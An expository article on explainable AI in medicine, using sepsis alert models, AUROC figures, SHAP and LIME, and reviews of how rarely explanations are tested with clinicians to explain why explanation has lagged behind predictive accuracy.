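# Why explainable AI in medicine has lagged behind predictive accuracy

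## What explanation means for a medical AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that aims to help people understand how a system arrives at its outputs. In medicine, AI systems read scans, suggest diagnoses, or flag patients who may be getting worse. Many are clinical decision support systems, which give clinicians predictions or advice about a particular patient. Medical AI systems have become much more accurate over the past decade, but methods for explaining them have improved more slowly, and researchers have seldom shown that an explanation helps a clinician.

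### One patient, one alert

Suppose a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a temperature of 38.4 °C. Her heart rate is 112, and her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, is 2.6, above the normal range. Her doctors worry about sepsis, an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure.

Suppose a hospital runs a system like Sepsis Watch, which Sendak, Futoma and colleagues built at Duke University's hospital and studied in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). The model takes in a patient's medical history and each new vital sign and laboratory result, and it computes a risk score every hour. If the score passes 60%, an iPad app shows the patient's card in red, and the nurse who watches the iPad phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat.

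The physician is likely to ask why the score is high, but Sepsis Watch's one-page fact sheet for staff stated that the model was not interpretable and did not give reasons for high scores. So the nurses began reading the patient's chart before they phoned, to prepare for the doctors' questions, a step the design team had not planned. In effect, the nurses were putting together an explanation by hand, though of the patient rather than the model.

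### How often the alert is right

A hospital will also want to know how far it can rely on such alerts. If 40 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the model raises an alert for 24 of them, its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who get an alert, is 60%. If it raises no alert for 816 of the other 960, its specificity, the share of people without the condition who get no alert, is 85%. The model has then raised 144 false alerts and 24 correct ones, so only one alert in seven is right. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and it is low here mainly because sepsis is uncommon.

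Real figures are similar to these. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health records company Epic Systems, computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic says 731 US hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and positive predictive value from 13% to 26%.

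Sensitivity and specificity change when the hospital moves the threshold. Researchers who want one number for the model itself usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 80 and 40, and three without it score 60, 30 and 10. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. For the second Epic version, Wong and colleagues found values between 0.82 and 0.92.

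However, an AUROC means little unless the reader knows what was paired. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same Epic model reached 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. AUROC also does not measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. At Duke, only about one in five patients above the 60% threshold had sepsis.

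### What the physician might mean by "why?"

The question "Why is this patient's sepsis score so high?" could be about the patient or about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that "explanation" in this field means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. If a tool reports that lactate added eight points to the score, the points reflect only an association the model found between lactate and sepsis. They don't show that lactate causes sepsis or that lowering it would help.

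If the physician is asking about the model, she may want to know why it gave this patient this score. The usual answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. SHAP, the best-known method for tables of clinical data, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average patient's risk is 10%, this patient's is 15%, and SHAP divides the difference into +2 percentage points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications. A counterfactual explanation answers the same question by stating how the output would change if named inputs were different, for example that the patient's score would have been 45 with a lactate of 1.2.

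Researchers call an explanation of one prediction "local" and an explanation of the whole model "global". A global explanation might show a clinician which inputs matter most across all patients, and whether predicted risk rises steadily with lactate or jumps at some value. Neither kind can replace the other, because an input that hardly matters on average may decide one patient's score, and a sensible list of reasons for one patient doesn't guarantee that the model treats the next one sensibly.

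Both kinds of account are post-hoc explanations when they come from a separate method applied after the model has been trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, built so that a person can follow its actual calculation. A hypothetical one for sepsis might give 2 points for a temperature above 38.3 °C, 2 for a heart rate above 110 and 3 for a lactate above 2, and raise an alert at 6 or more. Our patient scores 7. Her physician can check the sum by hand, so no second method is needed to explain it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it.

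Interpretability comes in degrees, and the type of model alone doesn't determine it. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) observe in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* that a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin writes that this can happen because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it proprietary. The first version of the Epic model was a logistic regression, a simple model that is essentially a weighted sum, but it was a black box because it was proprietary. The second version is also proprietary, and it adds up the outputs of a series of decision trees, so it would still not be easy to follow if it were published in full.

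### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can misdescribe how a model works in ways that are hard for a clinician to detect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person.

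The first version of the Epic sepsis model included antibiotics among its inputs, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) checked the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 using every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 using only predictions from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after a clinician's first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, no better than chance. Some of that last drop comes from having less data early in a stay, since a comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the Epic model dropped further, and Kamran and colleagues attribute most of its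 apparent accuracy to predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness.

When the doctor treating the woman with the cough orders antibiotics, the order pushes her score over the alert threshold, and the screen reads: "High risk because of fever, fast heart rate and raised lactate." (This screen is invented. Kamran and colleagues tested no explanations.) Any doctor would accept this explanation because it is medically sound and true of the patient, but it is false about the model, whose score mostly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. The doctor therefore mistakes the alert for a second opinion. A faithful message, "High risk mainly because you ordered antibiotics at 14:10", would look odd but be far more useful.

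An explanation can misrepresent how a model made its prediction for at least two reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples of explanatory text. This training rewards text that sounds right but does not guarantee that the text is faithful to how the model works. Rudin describes a stand-in model that reproduces the black box's predictions from different inputs. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in that used race could match many of the predictions while being wrong about how the model made them. Fever and antibiotic orders also tend to occur together, so a stand-in for a sepsis model could use one when the model used the other.

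The example fits the older Epic model better than its successor. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the second version's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But more than 100 health care organisations were using the first version in August 2025.

Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right won't reveal whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the reader, a judge in their example, believes it and uses it to make a serious decision. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*,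 apply this concern to medicine, where such explanations can produce misplaced confidence.

Even an interpretable model's explanations need to be checked. Rudin holds that such models supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that certain neural networks use to weigh parts of their input, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the network's reasoning.

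### Who wants explanations, and for what

Developers want explanations so that they can find faults. In the best-known case, retold by Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022) in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had more often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and its estimates would have counted against admitting some of the people in most danger. According to Markus and colleagues, the researchers could spot and correct the error because they had built an interpretable model. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a similar fault in a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays partly from marks specific to each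 hospital.

Clinicians have the narrower problem of deciding whether to act on a particular patient's score, often within minutes. They may later have to justify that decision to colleagues and to the patient.

Patients want to understand how the system affected their own care, and sometimes want to contest the result. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues report a proposal that patients should be able to demand four kinds of information, none of which is a feature attribution: how the system used their personal data, what risk of bias it carries, how well it performs, and how large a part it played in the decision.

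Regulators want to check a product, and the law can also entitle patients to information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, though lawyers still dispute the extent of this requirement.

A bar chart of SHAP values for one patient may be of some use to a physician but almost none to a regulator, who has to judge how the model behaves across all patients. Markus and colleagues argue that developers should choose the kind of explanation based on why it is needed. They also acknowledge that explanations take time to design and use, and that this effort may outweigh the benefit once a model has performed well enough in practice.

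### A short history

The output of early medical AI was easy to explain. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used hand-written rules and could print the ones that had led to a diagnosis. From about 1990, researchers began to apply neural networks to medical problems. These networks store what they learn as numerical weights instead of rules, and during that decade some researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. Rudin dates the study of interpretable machine learning to the early 1990s at the latest. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers and often millions of weights, became the main approach to image analysis in the 2010s, and the explanation methods now in common use came soon after. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, appeared in 2016, as did Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an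 image that influenced the output. SHAP followed in 2017. The Duke team started work on Sepsis Watch in those same years and made no deliberate effort to explain its output.

### Two words that authors use differently

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. Padmanabhan and colleagues use "interpretability" for the logic of the whole model and "explainability" for the reasons behind one prediction. Markus and colleagues define interpretability as how understandable an explanation is to people, and call a system explainable only if its explanation is also faithful. Rudin contrasts interpretable models with explained black boxes. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found no agreement on what an explanation is among 85 papers that had tried to define the terms. In July 2026, Mattioli and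 Pelillo still found no consensus on what makes an explanation adequate.

From here on, "interpretable" describes only models whose actual calculation a person can follow, which is Rudin's sense of the word. "Explanation" is broader and means any account of a model's output or workings. A "post-hoc" explanation is one that a separate method produces after training. "Explainable AI" refers to the whole field.

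## How far explanation lags behind prediction, and why it is hard to score

Researchers test medical AI's predictions on a few standard scales, so its accuracy is fairly easy to judge, but they have no such scale for its explanations. The best evidence on how far explanation lags is indirect, and comes mostly from reviewers who have counted how many studies include an explanation, show it to a clinician, or check that it works.

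### The record for prediction

Some of the strongest evidence on accuracy comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. In interim results, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

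Microsoft AI tested a more ambitious system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated cases leave out much of a real consultation, so the gap could be smaller on a hospital ward.

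Systems for portable scanners also score well. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies that tested AI on about 78,000 patients in places such as emergency departments, rural health centres and mobile vans. Median sensitivity was 93.6% and median specificity was 90.6%. In one study, from township health centres in China, the AI identified 70 of 76 people with tuberculosis from their chest X-rays. The local radiologists identified 25, but raised fewer false alarms.

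These figures probably overstate the systems' accuracy. Wadie and colleagues judged 14 of the 20 studies to be at high or very high risk of bias, most often because the researchers had not given every patient the same confirmatory test. In the other six studies, median sensitivity was 90% and median specificity 85%. None of the 20 studies measured whether patients ended up healthier.

The literature on brain tumours has a similar weakness. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covered 213 studies, and the 43 that reported an AUROC had a mean of 0.960. But only 40 of the 213 tested their model on a dataset other than the one used to develop it, and most of those 40 used another public dataset, not scans from a different hospital.

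A stricter test can reveal that a prediction model is much less accurate than it first appeared, as happened with the older Epic sepsis model. It is much harder to find out whether an explanation is worse than advertised.

### Missing explanations

A critic who says that explainability lags could mean that developers provide no explanations, that nobody tests the ones they provide, or that researchers test them and find that they do not help. The evidence for the first two claims comes from counts of published studies. The evidence for the third comes from experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, and their results are mixed.

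Explanations are often missing. Brak and colleagues found that 40 of the 213 brain tumour studies, or 19%, used any explanation method. They list 15 of the 40 individually but could not identify the method in eight of those. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) found a higher share, 47 of 127, or 37%, among systems that detect mouth cancer and its precursors in ordinary photographs. A single reviewer selected those studies, so the count is less reliable than the others.

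Wadie and colleagues also looked at whether explanations reached users. Fifteen of their 20 studies did not mention explainability. Three teams produced explanations while developing their systems but did not report showing them to users. Only two teams showed users anything that could count as an explanation. In mobile clinics in India, radiologists saw heat maps on chest X-rays. In villages in Madagascar, health workers saw boxes around the objects that the system had detected in microscope images, each with a confidence score. The boxes and scores arguably show more about what the system found than about why. Neither team checked whether users understood what they saw or whether it changed a decision.

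A team that only wants to know whether its model works may reasonably leave explanation for later. That could account for much of the gap in mouth cancer research, where no study had evaluated its system prospectively in a clinic. This is a weaker excuse for the point-of-care studies, 12 of which tested commercial products.

### Old methods on new models

When medical researchers do explain a model, they mostly use methods from 2016 and 2017. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies that used explanations and found SHAP in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Some studies used more than one. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and also found that SHAP was used most, followed by LIME, and that Grad-CAM was common in radiology and pathology. Of the 47 studies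 of mouth cancer photographs that included any explanation, 31 used Grad-CAM, three used SHAP and one used LIME.

Prediction models have changed faster than the methods for explaining them. Brak and colleagues report that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are the fastest-growing type of model for brain tumour scans. Goodmaker and colleagues found them in mouth cancer research mainly from 2024 onwards.

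Medical researchers still use the old explanation methods, although machine learning researchers have proposed many new ones and largely moved on to other kinds of explanation. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method. Only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, while 31% dealt with explanations in terms of higher-level concepts and 19% with the internal computations of networks.

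One reason may be that users have no good way to tell whether a newer method is better. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 53% said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Few respondents worked in healthcare, so the survey is only suggestive for medicine. But a hospital team choosing between SHAP and a newer method would face the same difficulty, because explanation methods have no equivalent of AUROC, the score the team could use to compare two sepsis prediction models.

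### Why predictions are easier to score

In brain tumour imaging, a shared score lets researchers compare models. Since 2012, the organisers of the annual BraTS competition have supplied scans on which experts have outlined the tumours, and entrants train models to draw the same outlines. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 90 and they agree on 80, the coefficient is 160/190, or about 0.84. According to Brak and colleagues, the best models now exceed 0.90, while two experts who outline the same whole tumour often score only 0.74 to 0.85 against each other.

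Developers also use the expert outlines to train the models. During training, software repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to bring its output closer to the recorded answer. Developers cannot do the same for explanations unless they have correct explanations to compare them with. If they use explanations written by people instead, they may get the kind of system that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, which learns to produce text that sounds right.

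A shared score does not guarantee progress. Brak and colleagues found no clear rise in Dice coefficients from year to year, although the studies used so many different datasets that a trend would be hard to see. The recorded answers used for scoring are also often poor. Only 10 of the 127 mouth cancer studies had biopsy results for every category of lesion, and 27 relied on the same collection of 131 photographs, which has no biopsy results at all. A biopsy could in principle have settled what each lesion was, but no test on a patient can settle whether an explanation of the model is right.

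Explanations are hard to score because they are claims about the model's calculation. A computer can record every step of that calculation, but in a network with millions of weights, nobody can turn the record into a short list of reasons to check an explanation against.

A correct answer would also depend on what the user wanted to know. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a breast lesion. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, she learns nothing from the map about whether the lesion is cancer or what to do next. They add that a counterfactual explanation can describe a model perfectly and still be useless, for example if it requires the user to change her age.

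Researchers can test explanation methods on artificial cases where they already know what the explanation should show. They can apply SHAP to a simple points score, or plant a cue in a set of training images and check whether a heat map highlights it. Such tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is weaker evidence that a method is good, since one that works on a points score may still fail on a large network.

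### Deleting inputs

For real models, researchers have to use substitutes for a correct answer. The most common automated test is to delete an input and see how the prediction changes. Suppose a black-box model gives the woman with the cough a sepsis score of 70, and a feature attribution ranks her lactate first, her heart rate second and her age third. Replacing only her lactate with an average value lowers the score to 45. Replacing only her heart rate lowers it to 60, and replacing only her age lowers it to 68. The higher-ranked inputs caused bigger drops, so the explanation passes.

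Deleting inputs one at a time is a sensible way to test an explanation, but it can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose the model adds 30 points if the doctor has ordered antibiotics, a blood culture, or both, and the doctor has ordered both. Deleting either order alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the 30 points. The tester would conclude that neither order matters and would mark down an explanation that correctly named them both. Deleting the two together would reveal the effect, but with 50 inputs there are 1,225 pairs to try, and far more groups of three or four.

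Deletion also creates data unlike any real patient's. A model trained on real patients may have had no examples of someone with failing circulation and an average lactate, so its score for such a patient may mean little. The same is true of a chest X-ray with a grey square over one lung. One remedy is to delete the highlighted inputs from all the training data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy falls. This new model has been trained on data with gaps, but it is not the model that the explanation described.

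Deletion tests are also somewhat circular when used to score SHAP. SHAP works by comparing a model's outputs with and without particular inputs, and a deletion test makes a similar comparison. The test may therefore favour SHAP over methods that define importance differently.

Another test is to scramble the model's weights and check whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot have depended much on the model. The test can rule out an explanation, but one that changes may still be wrong.

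Moshkovitz and colleagues note that these tests measure different aspects of faithfulness, so a method can pass one and fail another, and researchers can disagree about whether it is faithful. They found that 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness in some way, far more than ran any test with people. But only 35% of the practitioners they surveyed had used a quantitative measure to check an explanation, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

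### Asking experts

Medical researchers more often evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies that used some form of explanation and found 193 with any validation. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users and 74 on a mixture of approaches, while only 10 relied on quantitative measures. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe a similar habit across imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. Authors typically show a heat map or bar chart, observe that it agrees with medical knowledge, and perhaps report comments from a few clinicians.

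Expert review can show whether clinicians find an explanation readable and medically sensible, but not whether it is faithful to the model, and reviewers may prefer an unfaithful one. In the earlier sepsis example, a panel of physicians would probably prefer the false message about fever and lactate, because the true one about antibiotics sounds like a software fault.

A related method scores a heat map by how closely it matches the area a radiologist has outlined. It has the same flaw, although the numerical score makes it look more objective. If the model relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, a faithful heat map would highlight the corner and score near zero. The comparison tests the explanation only if the tester already knows that the model relies on the same area a radiologist would.

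User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. Researchers often compare people who receive an explanation with people who receive none. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues, with early results, that this comparison is flawed because nearly any explanation raises satisfaction compared with no explanation, unless it is obviously false. If so, researchers can learn little from a high rating about the method that produced the explanation.

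### Testing whether people do better

A more direct approach is to give people a task and see whether the explanation helps. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, which sorts evaluations by how closely they resemble real use. At one end, experts do their actual work, such as diagnosing patients. In the middle, lay people do a simplified task. At the other end, automated measures such as deletion involve no people. Tests closer to real work give more relevant evidence but are more expensive.

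Hospitals ultimately care about better performance, but an explanation can improve performance without being faithful to the model. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own and the model is right 90% of the time. Any text that persuades the doctors to follow the model on every case will raise their accuracy to 90%, even if the text is made up. The same text would be harmful at a hospital where the model was right only 70% of the time.

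An experiment needs at least two comparison groups to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of persuasion. One group sees the model's prediction with no explanation. The other sees a placebo that looks like an explanation but carries no information about how the model reached its output. If doctors with the placebo do as well as doctors with the real explanation, any benefit did not come from the explanation's content.

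The result of even a well-designed experiment depends on the clinicians, the accuracy of the model, the layout of the screen and the difficulty of the cases, so a benefit for junior doctors reading skin photographs may not carry over to intensive care nurses responding to sepsis alerts. Prediction benchmarks have the same problem, since models often do worse in a new hospital, but rerunning a model on another hospital's data takes much less effort than recruiting its staff for a new experiment.

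### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. The papers came from a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers, and covered all fields, not only medicine. The researchers kept the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms that suggested a test with people, and three people read and scored each one. Of these, 128 had a human evaluation, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic.

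That percentage is almost certainly too low. The second search kept a paper only if its abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so the search would have dropped a paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with twelve radiologists" unless it also used one of the listed phrases. The calculation counts all 18,001 papers that the search removed as having no human evaluation, although nobody checked them.

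The denominator is also broad, since it includes any paper with the right keywords, whether or not it proposed an explanation method or claimed that people would understand the result. Suh and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that some scientists use explanations to discover patterns in data, which probably doesn't require broad user testing. Team member Nora Smith told their employer, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast".

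Other counts suggest how large the error might be. In *Position*, another ICML paper, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that included user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 had been among the 18,254, the share would have been at least 3.3%. At the leading machine learning conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 11% of explainability papers claimed to include a user study. The figure was between 19% and 20% at one computer vision conference and one language processing conference. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that about one in five evaluated explanations with users.

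These later figures also have weaknesses. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but that is a small sample for judging more than 12,000 answers. The model also recorded only what each paper claimed and did not assess the quality of the user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. The true share of explanation papers with human tests is probably several per cent, and higher in some venues. This is well above 0.7%, but it still means that most explanation methods are published without evidence that they improve anyone's understanding.

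Existing tests with human users are often weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies they analysed had no baseline, no placebo explanations, or too little detail for others to repeat them, and that the participants and settings often differed greatly from those in real use. Suh and colleagues found that many studies used students to test tools meant for specialists, and some only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable. Others compared the new explanation with one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic, so the new one was almost certain to do better.

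Small samples add to the problem. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues read, several had only two or three experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that when diagnostic studies evaluated explanations at all, they often relied on brief feedback from a few clinicians or on some illustrative cases. This is understandable, because specialists are busy and expensive. But if only half of all radiologists would find a heat map useful, three radiologists chosen at random will all approve of it one time in eight. Approval is even more likely when the three also work with the developers.

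### Whether to stop inventing methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that machine learning researchers should spend less effort on new explanation methods and more on deciding what explanations are for and how to test them. Only 11% of the papers they examined formally defined their goal. The team does not ask for a pause in developing methods, and it exempts research on networks' internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

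Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" to mean clear goals and tests, which would apply to future methods as well, rather than theorems about current ones. This is their answer to the objection that the field is too young for firm foundations, and that it might be better to replace current methods, many of which are broken or misleading, than to build theory around them. Their answer seems right, since researchers need some test to know which methods to discard.

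Another argument is that quick, informal methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues lends this some support: 44% of respondents said that explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. But Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In the same survey, 24% of respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Some of the reported benefit may be real, particularly for finding faults in a model, where a developer can fix the fault and see whether accuracy improves. For other uses, respondents might have given similar ratings to explanations that told them nothing about the model.

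One objection is that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory trailing behind, so explanation might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success. Researchers could check whether a new network made fewer errors on a benchmark and keep what worked without knowing why. Explanation research has no such measure, so researchers may develop a hundred new methods and still not know which to use. The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can construct a usable score for explanations.

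In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a researcher who works on the problem with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun complains that evaluation now means testing explanations against every general-purpose criterion available. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a narrower approach. Researchers would first choose one task, such as deciding which sepsis alerts to ignore, and run an experiment to measure how well clinicians perform it with several kinds of explanation. They would then check whether an easily computed score, such as the result of a deletion test, predicts which explanations help most. If it does, developers could use that score to compare new methods for that task. If not, the score is not worth optimising.

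## Why complex models resist short explanations

An explanation on a clinician's screen has room for three or four reasons, but the calculation behind it may combine hundreds of inputs in millions of steps, so a short explanation leaves most of the calculation out. This does little harm with a simple points score, but with a complex model the missing part may be what the clinician needed, and she won't be able to tell that from the screen.

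### What makes a model complex

"Complexity" covers several properties that usually occur together. Each can improve a model's predictions, and each makes the model harder to summarise.

The simplest reason is the number of inputs. *Why predicting risk can't identify 'risk factors'* (Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps, 2022) puts the number of candidate inputs in routine health data at well over 30,000, mostly yes-or-no records of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A model that can use them all may pick up weak signals that a ten-item score would miss, but a list of top reasons then covers less of the prediction. Suppose a patient's sepsis score is 30 points above average, with five inputs contributing 3 points each and 55 others sharing the remaining 15. A screen that lists the top five accounts for only half of the difference.

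Models can also learn interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. A heart rate of 80 is reassuring in most patients with an infection, but less so in a patient taking beta blockers, which hold the heart rate down. A weighted sum must give heart rate the same weight in both patients. A model that learns the interaction can treat them differently, but then heart rate no longer has a single effect to report. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models on 24 datasets from medicine and other fields. Four models built from decision trees, which can learn interactions, had average accuracies of 82% to 83%. Logistic regression, which cannot learn them unless someone adds them by hand, averaged 79%. Trees can also learn thresholds, so interactions may not explain the whole gap.

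Complex models also have many parameters, the numbers that software adjusts during training. Image networks commonly have millions and large language models have billions, which lets them fit finer patterns if there is enough data. A large number of parameters doesn't by itself rule out explanation. A weighted sum of 1,000 inputs has about 1,000 parameters, and a person can still look up what any one of them does. But in a deep network, each layer works on the output of the layer before, so the effect of one parameter depends on many others.

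Finally, a network computes intermediate quantities, and training favours whichever ones reduce its errors. One such quantity might respond to a mixture of rib edges, image contrast and the label from a particular scanner. Radiologists have no word for that mixture, and a familiar term such as "consolidation" would misdescribe it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace the black-box problem to internal representations that nobody designed to be understood, which are often also the reason the models perform so well.

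### How SHAP and LIME work

For each patient, SHAP and LIME both reduce a complex model to a sum with one number per input. SHAP calculates these numbers using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings.

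To explain one patient's score, SHAP needs a set of reference patients for comparison. It then picks a subset of the inputs, keeps the patient's own values for those, fills in the rest from the reference patients, and averages the model's outputs. The average, written v(S), stands for what the model would predict if it knew only the inputs in subset S. Next, SHAP adds one more input, i, and records how much the average changes. It repeats this for every subset that leaves out i, and takes a weighted average of the changes:

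φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the subset S, and the sum runs over all subsets without i. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i when inputs arrive one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change an input makes when it arrives, over all possible orders.

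A patient's Shapley values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the reference average. Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with this property and two others. The other two are that an absent input gets zero, and that an input's value never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same.

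LIME makes at least a few hundred altered copies of the patient's record and runs the black box on each. It then fits a small weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies most like the patient, and reports the weights. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the black box f over the altered copies, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω is a penalty for using many inputs. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's developers chose these settings by rule of thumb, so the weights are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction.

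### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a model uses two findings, A and B. It predicts a risk of 0.70 if both are present and 0.10 otherwise. A second model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.30 for each finding present.

| Findings present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Shapley values for a patient with both findings can be calculated using a patient with neither as the reference. In the first model, A raises the prediction by 0.60 if it is added after B and by nothing if it is added before. The two orders are equally likely, so A's Shapley value is 0.30, and by the same reasoning so is B's. In the second model, each finding adds 0.30 in either order. Both models therefore give this patient the same prediction and the same explanation: a baseline of 0.10, plus 0.30 for A and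 0.30 for B.

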